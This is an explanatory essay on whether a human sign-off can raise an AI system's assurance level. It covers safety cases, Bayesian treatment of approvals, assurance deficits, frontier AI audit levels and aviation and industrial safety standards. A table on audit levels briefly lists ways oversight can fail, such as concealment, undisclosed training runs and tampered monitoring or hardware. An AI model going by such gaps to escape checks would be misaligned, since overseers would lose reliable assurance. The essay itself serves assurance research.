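# Should a human sign-off ever raise an AI system's assurance level?

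## What is an assurance level, and what does a sign-off change?

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system has a stated property such as safety. Regulators of reactors, railways and aircraft have long expected it from the people who build and run them, and some AI developers have begun to provide it. Someone with authority then reviews the evidence and argument and decides whether the system may go ahead. A sign-off is the record of that person's approval.

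Normally the sign-off follows the evidence. Sometimes an executive or a board approves a system even though part of the evidence is missing because a test failed or nobody had time to run it. Whether that approval makes up for the missing evidence or only lets the system run without it depends on what a sign-off changes.

### A safety case with a hole in it

Developers usually present the evidence in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, for regarding a system as safe enough to use in a particular setting. The developer writes it, a reviewer checks it, and a decision-maker uses it. The argument has to overturn the starting assumption that the system is unsafe.

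Suppose a hospital wants an AI system that drafts drug orders. The model sometimes gets a dose wrong. So the developer adds a separate piece of software, a dose check, which compares each order with the pharmacy's maximum and blocks anything above it. A very small safety case might go like this:

- **Claim:** in this hospital, with this version of the system, fewer than 1 in 100 of the over-limit orders that the model drafts get past the dose check.
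- **Argument:** every order goes through the dose check, the model has no way round it, and the check recognises an over-limit dose when it meets one.
- **Evidence:** a design review, which covers the first two steps of the argument, and a test in which engineers fed in 299 over-limit orders and the check blocked them all, which covers the last step.

If the check missed 1 order in 100, a clean run of 299 would happen slightly less than 5% of the time, so a clean run rules out that failure rate with 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for turning AI test results into deployment decisions, gives 29 clean trials for a failure rate of 1 in 10 and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. These figures assume that the trials resemble the orders the hospital will see and that they are independent, since 299 trials that share the same flaw provide little more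 evidence than one.

A safety case for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems) has the same structure but a much bigger claim. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the claim is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm, and the evidence includes capability tests and reports from outside experts who tried to make it behave dangerously.

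Suppose instead that the release date is Monday and the engineers have not run the test. The design review is still good and supports most of the argument, but there is an evidence gap because nothing supports the step about recognising an over-limit dose. The hospital's director looks at the file, decides the system is needed, and signs.

Even a complete file would not have settled everything. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire. They warn that safety cases can decay into paperwork, a problem highlighted by the review into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod. They also concede that there is no robust evidence that the method is effective. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that adoption among AI developers is still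 limited. But a safety case at least makes missing evidence visible, because each piece of evidence supports a specific step of the argument.

### Risk, knowledge and permission

Three questions about the drug-order system are easy to confuse: how dangerous it is, how well anyone knows that danger, and whether the hospital may use it. The missing test and the signature show that these questions are separate.

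Skipping the test doesn't change how dangerous the dose check is. The software is the same either way, and it may be flawless. But without the test, the hospital can no longer say that the check misses fewer than 1 order in 100. The director's signature doesn't change the danger either, and it doesn't replace the 299 trials that were never run. It allows the ward to start using the system on Monday.

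If the engineers add a second dose check, the risk probably falls, but nobody knows by how much until someone tests the check. If the test shows that the check lets 20 of the 299 orders through, the engineers know more about the risk, but the result is bad. A failed test and a skipped test both leave the claim without support, but only the failed test provides evidence against it. Srivastava marks a claim "refuted" when evidence shows a violation and "unresolved" when crucial evidence is inadequate, and insists that unresolved does not mean safe.

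A sign-off can still have indirect effects, which is probably why people credit it with more than it does. The director might approve the system for one ward only, require a pharmacist to read every order, and give the engineers thirty days to run the test. Those conditions could reduce the risk and lead to the missing evidence, but the reduction would come from the pharmacist's reading and the evidence from the test. If nobody runs the test within thirty days, that evidence will still be missing despite the sign-off.

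Srivastava makes this separation a rule by requiring separate records for the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the deployment decision. An exception to the method's rules needs a reason, an approver and an expiry date, and it doesn't change the evidence status of any claim. The rule clearly expresses the view that a signature belongs only in the decision record. The method is one independent researcher's proposal, and nobody has yet shown that it improves decisions.

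### What an assurance level grades

*Security Assurance*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a definition of assurance as the grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved. An assurance level grades those grounds by how much checking somebody did, how rigorous it was and how independent the checkers were.

An assurance level expresses confidence in a finding, though it is easy to misread as a safety score. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

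Missing evidence lowers such a grade, sometimes sharply. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype with four ratings. If assessors lack the access to rate even one component of a stage in the system's life cycle, that stage gets the lowest rating, and any stage with the lowest rating gives the whole system that rating. Srivastava's scale for individual safeguards fits the dose check well. A safeguard is at level 1 once its design has passed review, level 2 once measurements under realistic challenge meet a threshold fixed in advance, and level 3 once an independent party has verified those measurements. Without its test, the dose check stays at level 1 regardless of the director's seniority.

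Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of frontier AI companies. At the higher levels, the audit covers the whole company, not only one product. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below.

| Level | Duration | Access | Checking | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions through an interface, with safety filters on or off; some internal information; written statements from the company | The auditors' own tests for dangerous capabilities, limited attempts to break the safeguards, interviews with key staff | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
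| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; safety cases; records of decisions | Repeating a sample of the company's own tests, longer attacks on safeguards, confirming that the audited model is the deployed one | Problems in systems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and safety-related internal communications | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions, including safety exceptions, as they happen | Collusion between several parties; tampered monitoring or hardware |
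| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; short-notice inspection of sites | Several independent teams, verification of the hardware, unannounced visits | Evasion methods that even well-funded designers have not thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Companies had already piloted AAL-1 audits when they wrote in January 2026. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 perhaps in 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost between $300,000 and $600,000, and that the highest level would cost several million dollars a year, but they call these estimates very uncertain.

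The lowest level on this scale, AAL-1, involves something like a signature. Auditors at that level rely heavily on formal statements by company staff and take them largely at face value. At AAL-2, they base their conclusions mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, so moving up the scale means relying less on people's statements.

Auditors also inspect executives' approvals. An AAL-2 team reads release checklists and decision records, and one of the sample conclusions is that the company followed its release procedure. A sign-off is good evidence for that claim. The hospital director's signature likewise supports the claim that the director approved the system. It supports the claim about the dose check only to the extent that the director is more likely to sign when the check works than when it doesn't.

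### Why AI Safety Levels are something else

Assurance levels are easy to confuse with the AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, used by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. ASLs are groups of technical and operational safeguards. The ASL-3 protections, for instance, include filters that block dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users and security measures. The term also covered models until October 2024, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research centre, likewise describes AI Safety Levels as the policy's name for the mitigations it required.

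In the hospital, an ASL would correspond to stating that the system runs with a dose check, while an assurance level would correspond to how thoroughly anyone has shown that the check works. The two are related, since ASL-3 includes continual testing of the safeguards by people trying to defeat them, which yields evidence. But a company can install stronger safeguards and for a while know less about how well they work than it knew about the old ones.

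Anthropic found that lists of required controls were too rigid and has moved away from them. Its current policy keeps ASLs as labels for the protections on existing models. For more capable systems, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. This brings the policy closer to a safety case and makes the quality of the evidence more important.

### Waivers and accepted risks

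In the hospital example, the director's signature could be either of two formal acts. A waiver is permission not to meet a specific requirement, usually for a stated system, reason and period. If hospital rules require a test of every dose check before release, the director can waive that rule for this system until the end of the month. Risk acceptance is a decision to proceed despite a stated residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Here the director would accept, say, one missed overdose for every 100 overdoses the model drafts.

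The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), the standard for managing hazards in American weapons programmes, defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. Under this definition, acceptability depends on the authority's willingness, so a signature can make a risk acceptable without any change to the machine. Anyone who takes "acceptable" to mean "small" will mistake the signature for a finding about the hazard.

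Accepting risk is more awkward after a skipped test than after a failed one. With a failed test, the director knows roughly what risk to accept, because the check let through 20 of 299 orders. If the test was skipped, the director can still waive the rule, but any residual risk written on the form is a guess because no test measured it. Srivastava would allow either an upper bound on the residual risk or an open admission that no bound can be given, but would never let a blank count as zero.

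### Three answers

On the strictest view, a sign-off never raises an assurance level, because the level grades evidence about the system and an approval is not such evidence. This rule is simple to apply, but it may ignore useful information. If the director turns down most untested systems and approves this one, an outsider might reasonably have a little more confidence in the dose check.

A more permissive answer is that a sign-off may raise the level when it reflects expert judgement. Suppose the director trained as a pharmacist, has read the dose check's code and knows that four other hospitals run the same software without trouble. That is real knowledge, and AI developers already rely on knowledge like it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of 20 organisations, most of which combined measurements with expert judgement, though few disclosed their full methods.

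Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, suggest a way to open such a signer's understanding to challenge. The signer would write a statement, structured like a small safety case, and support it by showing that they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the case for safety. Barrett and colleagues have devised tests for this but have not yet given them to anyone. The statement's main claim is that the signer understands enough to decide, and that could be true even if nobody has established that the system is safe.

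The problem with this answer is that the director could write down the reading of the code and the record of the four hospitals in the safety case, where a reviewer could check them. If they are good evidence, they would then raise the level even if the director refused to sign. Defenders of this answer therefore need to show that the approval still adds something of value once the reasons are written down, or that some expert judgement is sound but can't be written down. They also need to say how independent the expert must be.

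Urgent need can justify using a system at a lower assurance level, but it does not raise the level the system has reached. Suppose flu has emptied the pharmacy, exhausted doctors are writing orders by hand, and the untested system is very likely safer than they are. Waiting for the test would harm patients, and a rule that ignores this harm looks perverse. Brundage and colleagues already let the required level vary with the cost of an audit and the consequences of its errors, and the harm from delay seems to belong on the same list. That would justify requiring a lower level, but the system's own level would stay the same, because an empty pharmacy is not evidence that the dose check works. A bolder view is that a sign-off may stand in for evidence when the need is urgent. This would mean entering the director's signature where the test result should be, and the next hospital to read the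 file would think somebody had run the test.

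## Can a signature count as evidence that a system is safe?

A signature can be evidence in the ordinary sense. An observation supports a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and most directors are probably at least slightly more likely to sign for a dose check that works than for one that doesn't. How much a signature should change someone's mind depends on how often the director signs for systems that don't work and on what that person already knows.

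### What a signature tells an outsider

Take a doctor at the hospital who has not seen the safety case. The doctor thinks it 90% likely that the system is safe, which here means only that the dose check misses fewer than 1 in 100 over-limit orders. Then the doctor learns that the director has signed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information, gives the new odds:

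posterior odds = prior odds × P(signs | safe) / P(signs | unsafe)

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. P(signs | safe) is the chance that the director signs if the system is safe, and P(signs | unsafe) is the chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is the first chance divided by the second.

Suppose a lenient director signs 99% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones. The ratio is 1.1, so the odds rise from 9 to 9.9 and the probability from 90% to about 91%. A selective director who signs 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones has a ratio of 4.5. That raises the odds to 40.5 and the probability to about 98%. The same sums are easier to follow with 1,000 systems, of which 900 are safe:

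| | Lenient director | Selective director |
|---|---|---|
| Signs, out of 900 safe systems | 891 | 810 |
| Signs, out of 100 unsafe systems | 90 | 20 |
| Likelihood ratio of a signature | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Probability of safety after a signature | about 91% | about 98% |
| Probability of safety after a refusal | about 47% | about 53% |

The lenient director's signature is almost no evidence that a system is safe, because 91% of the systems that carry it are safe, compared with 90% of all the systems reviewed. A refusal from the same director is a serious warning. The selective director's signature is much stronger evidence of safety, but being that selective means turning away 90 safe systems.

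Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good used the logarithm of this ratio to weigh evidence while breaking codes in the Second World War. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, recommend it as one way to judge the evidence in a safety case. They point out that a claim may be highly probable mostly because it was already probable before the evidence was considered.

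By this measure, the missing test would have given the doctor much stronger evidence than a director's signature. A dose check that never misses would block all 299 over-limit orders, while one that misses 1 in 100 would block them all about 5% of the time. If those are the only two possibilities, blocking all 299 has a likelihood ratio of about 20 and raises the doctor's confidence from 90% to about 99.5%. Matching that would take signatures from two selective directors or thirty-two lenient ones, all judging independently.

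The test's ratio also comes from simple sampling arithmetic. The directors' percentages are invented, and a real director's would be hard to find out, because somebody would need to know how many of the refused systems were safe, and those systems never ran.

### Reading the same file twice

A pharmacist who has read the whole safety case is in a different position from the doctor. The pharmacist has already taken account of the file, so the relevant ratio is now

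P(signs | safe, file) / P(signs | unsafe, file)

Suppose the director decides using only what is in the file. The file is the same whether or not the dose check has a hidden flaw, so the director is exactly as likely to sign for a flawed check as for a sound one. The ratio is 1, and a pharmacist who was 90% confident in the check before the signature should remain 90% confident after it.

Bloomfield and Rushby derive a more general version. If E1 is the evidence already in hand, E2 the new evidence and C the claim, then

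P(C | E1 and E2) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1)

New evidence therefore helps most when we wouldn't expect it from the old evidence alone, but would expect it if the claim were also true. After one successful round of tests, people expect another success, so they advise looking for something different, such as an analysis of the code. If a director signs whenever the file looks good, a pharmacist who has seen that the file looks good will expect the signature.

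This result assumes that the pharmacist got everything out of the file that the director did. People miss things in long documents, and a director with a sharper eye might notice if the pharmacy's table of maximum doses left out children. The director's signature would then suggest that an expert looked and found no such problem. But the information comes from the director's review, and the director can write down what it covered. Without such a record, a manager, a director and a board member may each sign partly because the others did, and their signatures will look like three separate findings when only one person studied the file.

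### The case for expert judgement

A defender of sign-offs can reply that engineering has always depended on judgement that no test can replace. In aviation, for example, regulators want catastrophic failures in airliners to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that it would take about 115,000 years to support such a figure by testing alone. With no other information, a system that has run for a given time without failing has only about an even chance of running for as long again.

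Yet airliners do get certified, and their safety record is good. Certification is possible because engineers start with confidence in how the software was built. If they are 95% confident that it contains no critical faults, a failure-free test makes it likely that the system will run without failure for another ten times the length of the test. That 95% is a judgement, and the testing would be far from adequate without it, so judgement is a necessary part of the safety case.

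An approver may also know something that the file leaves out. The director might have heard in confidence that the supplier withdrew an earlier version of the dose check, and might have questioned the supplier until satisfied that the new version fixes the fault. In that case the signature carries information that the pharmacist lacks, and ignoring it would be a mistake.

The aviation example, though, supports only judgement backed by reasons. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that engineers justify their prior confidence, for instance by showing how they checked the software against its specification. The director's knowledge can also go into the safety case if it is justified in the same way.

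They also separate a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". A signature proves the measured claim, "The director signed on Friday", but somebody still has to argue from that to the useful claim, "The check misses fewer than 1 in 100 over-limit orders". They illustrate the danger of confusing the two with American bombers in the Second World War. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes hit badly in the engine had not returned, so the engine needed more armour, although the figures had seemed to show that the fuselage did.

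The director's knowledge that four other hospitals use the dose check without trouble could have the same defect, because hospitals that had trouble may have stopped using it. A reviewer needs to see the claim in the file, not just a signature, to ask whether any did and how many over-limit orders the four hospitals saw. If they saw twelve in total, a check that misses 1 in 100 such orders would still have had a clean record 89% of the time, so their experience would be very weak evidence.

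Once the reasons are in the case, the signature should get no further weight for them, because the hospital would be counting the same knowledge twice. Confidential information is harder to handle, but an independent assessor could examine it and report on it without making it public. The last possibility is a hunch, where an experienced person feels sure but can't fully say why.

### Asking experts for their judgement

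Structured expert elicitation uses formal methods to get probabilities from experts and combine them. It grew out of the Delphi method of the 1960s, in which experts answer in several rounds and see anonymous feedback after each round. Later methods give more weight to experts who perform better. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a study of whether language models can stand in for the experts, structured methods are now standard in high-stakes fields, including nuclear regulation.

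*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a version called IDEA, short for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. If the hospital used it for the dose check, it would work roughly like this:

1. Each expert studies the background material alone, estimates how often the check will miss an over-limit order, and writes down the reasons.
2. The organisers compare the answers, using the median so that one extreme guess doesn't distort the picture. The group then discusses the points on which its members disagree most.
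3. Each expert gives a second estimate in light of the discussion.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates.

The questions also follow a format designed to reduce overconfidence. The answers are still opinions, but a reviewer can see how far the experts disagreed and why. A sign-off is a single yes, often given without reasons, from a person who also has to decide whether the ward opens on Monday. It is less rigorous than even the surveys some AI developers have run among their own staff.

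How much to trust the resulting numbers depends on how well calibrated the experts are. An expert is well calibrated if about 90% of the things they call 90% likely turn out to be true. A pharmacist who predicts errors every week can learn this from experience, but someone who estimates the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened gets no such feedback. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of a technical workshop, calls calibration against real outcomes a key unresolved challenge. Few people know both AI development and the field in which the harm would occur, and different groups of experts disagree. Language models that reproduced the human estimates would not show that the numbers can be trusted, since nobody knows how good the human estimates are.

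Elicitation is therefore a better way to use a hunch than a signature is, but it can't yet replace a test for rare AI harms. In the hospital there is little reason to rely on it for long, because the engineers could run the 299 trials.

### What assurance theory does with a gap

Safety-case researchers have studied the problem of missing evidence for years, and approval plays a small part in their answers. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) uses the term "assurance deficit" for any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence. The term covers more than missing evidence, since it includes doubts about whether the testers followed the procedure or tested the right version.

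They propose writing two linked arguments. In the safety argument, the developers explain how they have dealt with each hazard. In the confidence argument, they explain why anyone should believe the safety argument, list the deficits and show why the remaining ones are tolerable. Some deficits always remain, because engineers could go on collecting evidence forever.

A deficit matters partly because it may conceal counter-evidence. Hawkins and colleagues call it a blind spot and suggest asking what a check would probably find. For example, if nobody has checked a program for infinite loops, how likely is it that a check would find one? An argument for tolerating the gap has to show that serious counter-evidence is unlikely, that the rest of the case barely depends on what is missing, or both.

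One deficit in their insulin pump example is easy to accept. A word processor might have corrupted the pump's design document, but there are no reports of the program doing this, and tests on the actual pump would reveal an error in the document. The hospital's missing test is much harder to accept, because nobody knows whether the dose check would pass and no other evidence supports the step about recognising an over-limit dose.

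Hawkins and colleagues list four ways to reduce a deficit. Engineers can change the design, restrict how people use the system, add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, or strengthen the confidence argument, for instance with more thorough tests. Deciding whether the remaining deficit is worth fixing takes expert judgement. An approver can make that judgement, but has to support it with an argument about that particular deficit.

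The Assurance 2.0 framework (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) is stricter. Anyone who doubts a step in the argument attaches the doubt to that step as a "defeater". Until the defeater is answered, the step and every claim that relies on it count as unsupported. The developers can refute the defeater with evidence, change the system or the argument so that it no longer applies, or accept it as a residual doubt if the problem is insignificant.

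In the hospital, the defeater would be "nobody has tested whether the check recognises an over-limit dose". It leaves the top claim unsupported but doesn't make it false, and the director can't remove it just by accepting it. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a residual doubt only if the chance of having misjudged it, combined with the worst that could follow, falls below a set threshold. They class a doubt like this one as significant, so developers have to eliminate or mitigate it, because a missed overdose can kill a patient and no evidence puts an upper limit on how often one will occur. Smaller doubts may remain if there are few enough of them, which might mean ten but not a hundred.

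A simpler scheme gives the same result. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes a score that counts resolved defeaters against the total. A case with ten defeaters, eight of them resolved, scores 8|10. If the director accepts the other two, the case can go forward, but the score stays at 8|10.

Assurance 2.0 sets a demanding standard. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, argues that people should be sure they have attended to every doubt and objection. Bloomfield and Rushby add that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, though they are writing mainly about traditional systems such as flight controls. Nobody understands a frontier model that well. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, still apply the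 method to frontier AI, and they too class a step as unsupported when investigation confirms the doubt about it. If this standard leaves most frontier safety cases full of unsupported claims, that result may be accurate.

### How a number can hide a gap

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve proposals for calculating confidence in an assurance argument. For nine of them, they found examples in which the method gave an implausible answer. Two of the other three came without a worked example that they could reproduce. Scoring the signature and every other piece of evidence, then using a formula to combine the scores into one confidence figure, would be roughly the same kind of method.

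One of their examples has 21 hazards, each with its own evidence. They changed the evidence about one hazard from mostly favourable to strongly unfavourable. The system's overall safety score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, and the method still rated the argument acceptable. They then relabelled nineteen of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score dropped to 0.079.

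One method for rating a list of hazards includes the question "Is there information on the competency of the personnel?" Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers with a long and well-documented history of incompetence. That history counts as information on their competency, so the answer is yes and the list earns a high rating. A form that records only whether an executive has approved the system would have the same flaw.

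In their reply, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that most of the bad results arise because the methods calculate confidence before anyone has checked that the argument holds together. They would check the logic and investigate the doubts first, so one unsupported hazard among 21 would stop the assessment even if the other 20 were well supported. They also no longer recommend their earlier formulas for general use, because these gave very low confidence for almost any large argument.

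This is a good answer to the problem of strong evidence hiding missing evidence, but it does less about the NASA report's other complaint, that nobody has shown the experts' input figures to be trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the figures are subjective and use them mainly to compare arguments and find weak spots. They cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as a warning. Engineers were seriously worried about how the seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on numerical estimates that made a disaster look far less likely than it was.

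The doctor's 98% needs the same caution, because a person who sees only that figure can't tell that nobody ran the test. The figure is still a reasonable summary of what the doctor knows, if the assumptions about the director are right.

### The dispute over frontier AI safety cases

Researchers working on AI safety cases disagree about whether the files that approvers receive are good enough. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that frontier AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the practice. In aerospace or nuclear power, engineers start the case at the beginning of development, so it influences what they build. In much of the work on frontier AI, researchers instead try to justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that tests have not found it doing anything dangerous. The paper argues that an aircraft engine is safe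 because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that tests are only one part of the case for its safety.

Feakins and colleagues fear that this leads to "paper safety", in which the document exists to confirm a decision. The problem also occurs outside AI. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) lists confirmation bias, after-the-fact assurance and paperwork exercises among the weaknesses of current practice in general. Feakins and colleagues also discuss the view of AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence.

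The criticism seems right about timing but somewhat hard on the researchers. Developers discover much of what a frontier model can do after they train it, so testing the finished model will always matter more than testing a finished engine. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the testing methods are rigorous and that some of the work they criticise mentions earlier stages of development.

If Feakins and colleagues are right about timing, signatures on frontier models are weaker evidence than they look. An approver who sees the safety case only once the model is finished reads what its builders chose to include and shares their blind spots. One who followed the project from the start would have had more chances to see unwelcome results. Even then, Feakins and colleagues give the signature a limited role. The developers document what they did about each risk, and a "risk owner" decides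 whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Under the British rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, the owner may stop when further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains.

### Why a better bet is not a higher level

None of this means that the doctor should ignore the signature. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for overall risk that shows why:

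R = P × R(ok) + (1 − P) × R(not ok)

P is the probability that the safety argument is correct, R(ok) is the risk if it is, and R(not ok) is the risk if it isn't. Suppose the ward would see one missed overdose a year if the argument is correct and fifty if it isn't. If P is 90%, the doctor should expect 5.9 missed overdoses a year. The lenient director's signature lowers that to about 5.5, and the selective director's to about 2.2. A difference of that size could reasonably affect whether the doctor uses the system.

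An assurance level, by contrast, indicates what somebody has verified. For example, DO-178C, the standard for commercial aircraft software, has levels that run down from A, which is for the most critical software. Rushby (2017) counts 71 objectives that developers must meet at Level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D. A program that has met only the 26 objectives for Level D stays at that level even if its developers' managers trust it.

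A check with a lower assurance level can even be more likely to work than one with a higher level. Suppose a dose check comes from a supplier with such a good record that everyone is 99% sure it works before any test. On Srivastava's scale it stays at level 1, because only its design has passed review. People give a new supplier's check a 50% chance of working, and it then blocks all 299 over-limit orders in a realistic test. The result raises that check to level 2 and the probability that it works to about 95%, which is still lower than the first check's 99%.

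The assurance level is still useful because other people can inspect the work behind it. When the new supplier changes its software, the engineers know which trials to rerun. They would have nothing to rerun if the level rested on a reputation. If it turns out that the supposedly selective director signed nearly everything, the doctor's 98% falls back to about 91%, but the results of the 299 trials do not change.

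## Does it matter who signs?

The director, the engineer who wrote the dose check, an outside assessor or the hospital's board could sign for it. Each knows different things about the system and has different reasons to approve it, so their signatures differ as evidence. Some safety standards make the assurance level depend on who did the checking, which is the best reason to doubt the rule that a sign-off never raises the level.

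### Four possible signatories

| Signatory | What they have seen | What they gain from a yes | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who wrote the dose check | The code, the failed attempts and the shortcuts | The end of the project, with no rework | The quality of the work |
| Independent assessor | The safety case, a sample of the records, perhaps some of the tests | Little, or another contract if the supplier chose the assessor | The finding that the evidence supports the claim |
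| Hospital director | Usually a summary, along with the pressures on the wards | A Monday start and the credit for it | The decision to run the system |
| Hospital board | A shorter summary, usually from the director | A hospital that meets its targets | The supervision of the director |

People with more authority have usually seen less of the evidence. For example, an engineer might remember that a check crashed twice before it worked, but the board may never hear about the crashes. If the board relies on the director's summary, its approval adds little assurance beyond the director's signature.

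Someone who gains from approval is also likely to sign for more unsafe systems. The selective director signed for only 20% of unsafe systems. If a bonus for opening on Monday raised that to 60%, the signature's likelihood ratio would fall from 4.5 to 1.5.

Responsibility for harm should make people less willing to sign, since a director who could face prosecution has a good reason to refuse. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), a British industry group's guide to checking safety equipment, reminds owners of hazardous plant that they have a duty of care and that most developed countries punish negligence severely.

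Under the guide, assessors recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection, but the owner remains responsible for the plant. An assessor's signature therefore records a finding about the evidence, while a signature from an executive or board records a decision about what to do.

### When independence is part of the level

DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, requires some of its objectives to be met "with independence", which means that someone other than the author must verify the work and the developer must document the separation. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reconstructs the argument behind each level of the standard. It lists ten claims that need independent verification at Level B but not at Level C, including the claim that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. Two further additions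 concern how much of the program the tests exercise.

Independence accounts for even more of the step from Level B to Level A. *DO-178C Guidance*, by Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, lists 21 objectives that require independence at Level B and 33 at Level A, although Level A has only two more objectives in total. Other counts are three lower at each level, so the difference is still twelve.

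Suppose two suppliers write the same software, run the same tests and get the same results. The first lets its programmers verify their own work, while the second has the programmers' colleagues do it. Only the second supplier can meet the independence objectives for Level B, so the level can depend on who checked the software.

The dose check helps explain why this is reasonable. Imagine the pharmacy allows at most 4 grams of paracetamol a day, and the engineer misreads this as 4 grams per order. The engineer bases both the check and 299 test orders on that misreading, so each test order is for more than 4 grams. The check blocks them all, but on the ward it lets through three 2-gram orders for the same patient on the same day.

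A colleague who writes the test orders from the pharmacy's rule has a fair chance of including split doses. Suppose the colleague would repeat the engineer's mistake one time in five, and a correct check would pass either set of tests. For this flaw, a pass on the engineer's own tests has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the check passes whether or not the engineer misread the rule. A pass on the colleague's tests has a ratio of 5. If the pharmacist was 90% sure that the engineer had read the rule correctly, that confidence should stay at 90% after a pass on the engineer's tests and rise to about 98% after a pass on the colleague's.

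The numbers are invented, but the standards for aircraft software make the same separation. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, covers the tools used to build and check flight software. *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024), a clarification from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group, explains that one of its independence requirements means that a tool's developers should not write its validation cases at the two most demanding tool levels.

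Holloway and Graydon put the independence requirements in the confidence argument, which seems the right place for them. Whether source code complies with its requirements doesn't depend on who checks it, but an independent check gives other people a better reason to believe the result.

An independent reviewer can still miss errors in the requirements. DO-178C relies on a separate process to get the system's requirements right, and Holloway and Graydon warn that developers who follow the standard may correctly implement bad requirements. If the pharmacy's table of maximum doses leaves out children, even a colleague who carefully tests the check against that table will probably pass it. Holloway and Graydon also report that the committee behind DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed much less on why, especially on why an objective applied at one level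 and not another. How much independence each level requires therefore rests partly on engineers' collective judgement.

### How far removed the assessor must be

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. Its safety integrity levels (SILs) set how reliably a safety function must work. A SIL is a target that engineers derive from the danger, so it isn't quite the same as an assurance level. But developers can't properly claim to have met the target without a functional safety assessment, which the standard defines as an "investigation, based on evidence".

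The required independence of the assessor rises with the SIL. Sammarco and Fries (2003), in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, adapted the standard's 1998 edition for American mines:

- **SIL 1:** an independent person, meaning someone with no part in the work under assessment and no direct responsibility for it.
- **SIL 2:** an independent person or an independent department.
- **SIL 3:** an independent department or a third party, with a recommendation against relying on an independent person alone.

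They also list reasons to choose a more independent assessor, including a complex or novel design, new technology and a lack of service history. Yokogawa, which makes industrial control equipment, says in its guide *Functional Safety Assessments* that the 2010 edition still ties the assessor's independence to the highest SIL in the system.

Omron, another maker of control equipment, reproduces advice from the standard's publisher that the third party may be an organisation within the same company if its management and other resources are separate from those of the main development. A small firm, however, may need to hire an outsider even where the standard asks only for an independent person.

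Before signing, the assessor in the mining guidance reviews the developers' documents, analyses how they have dealt with the risks and selects tests to witness. The final report lists every document the assessor examined, the safety claims that lack sufficient support and the work that remains, so a reader can see what the signature covers.

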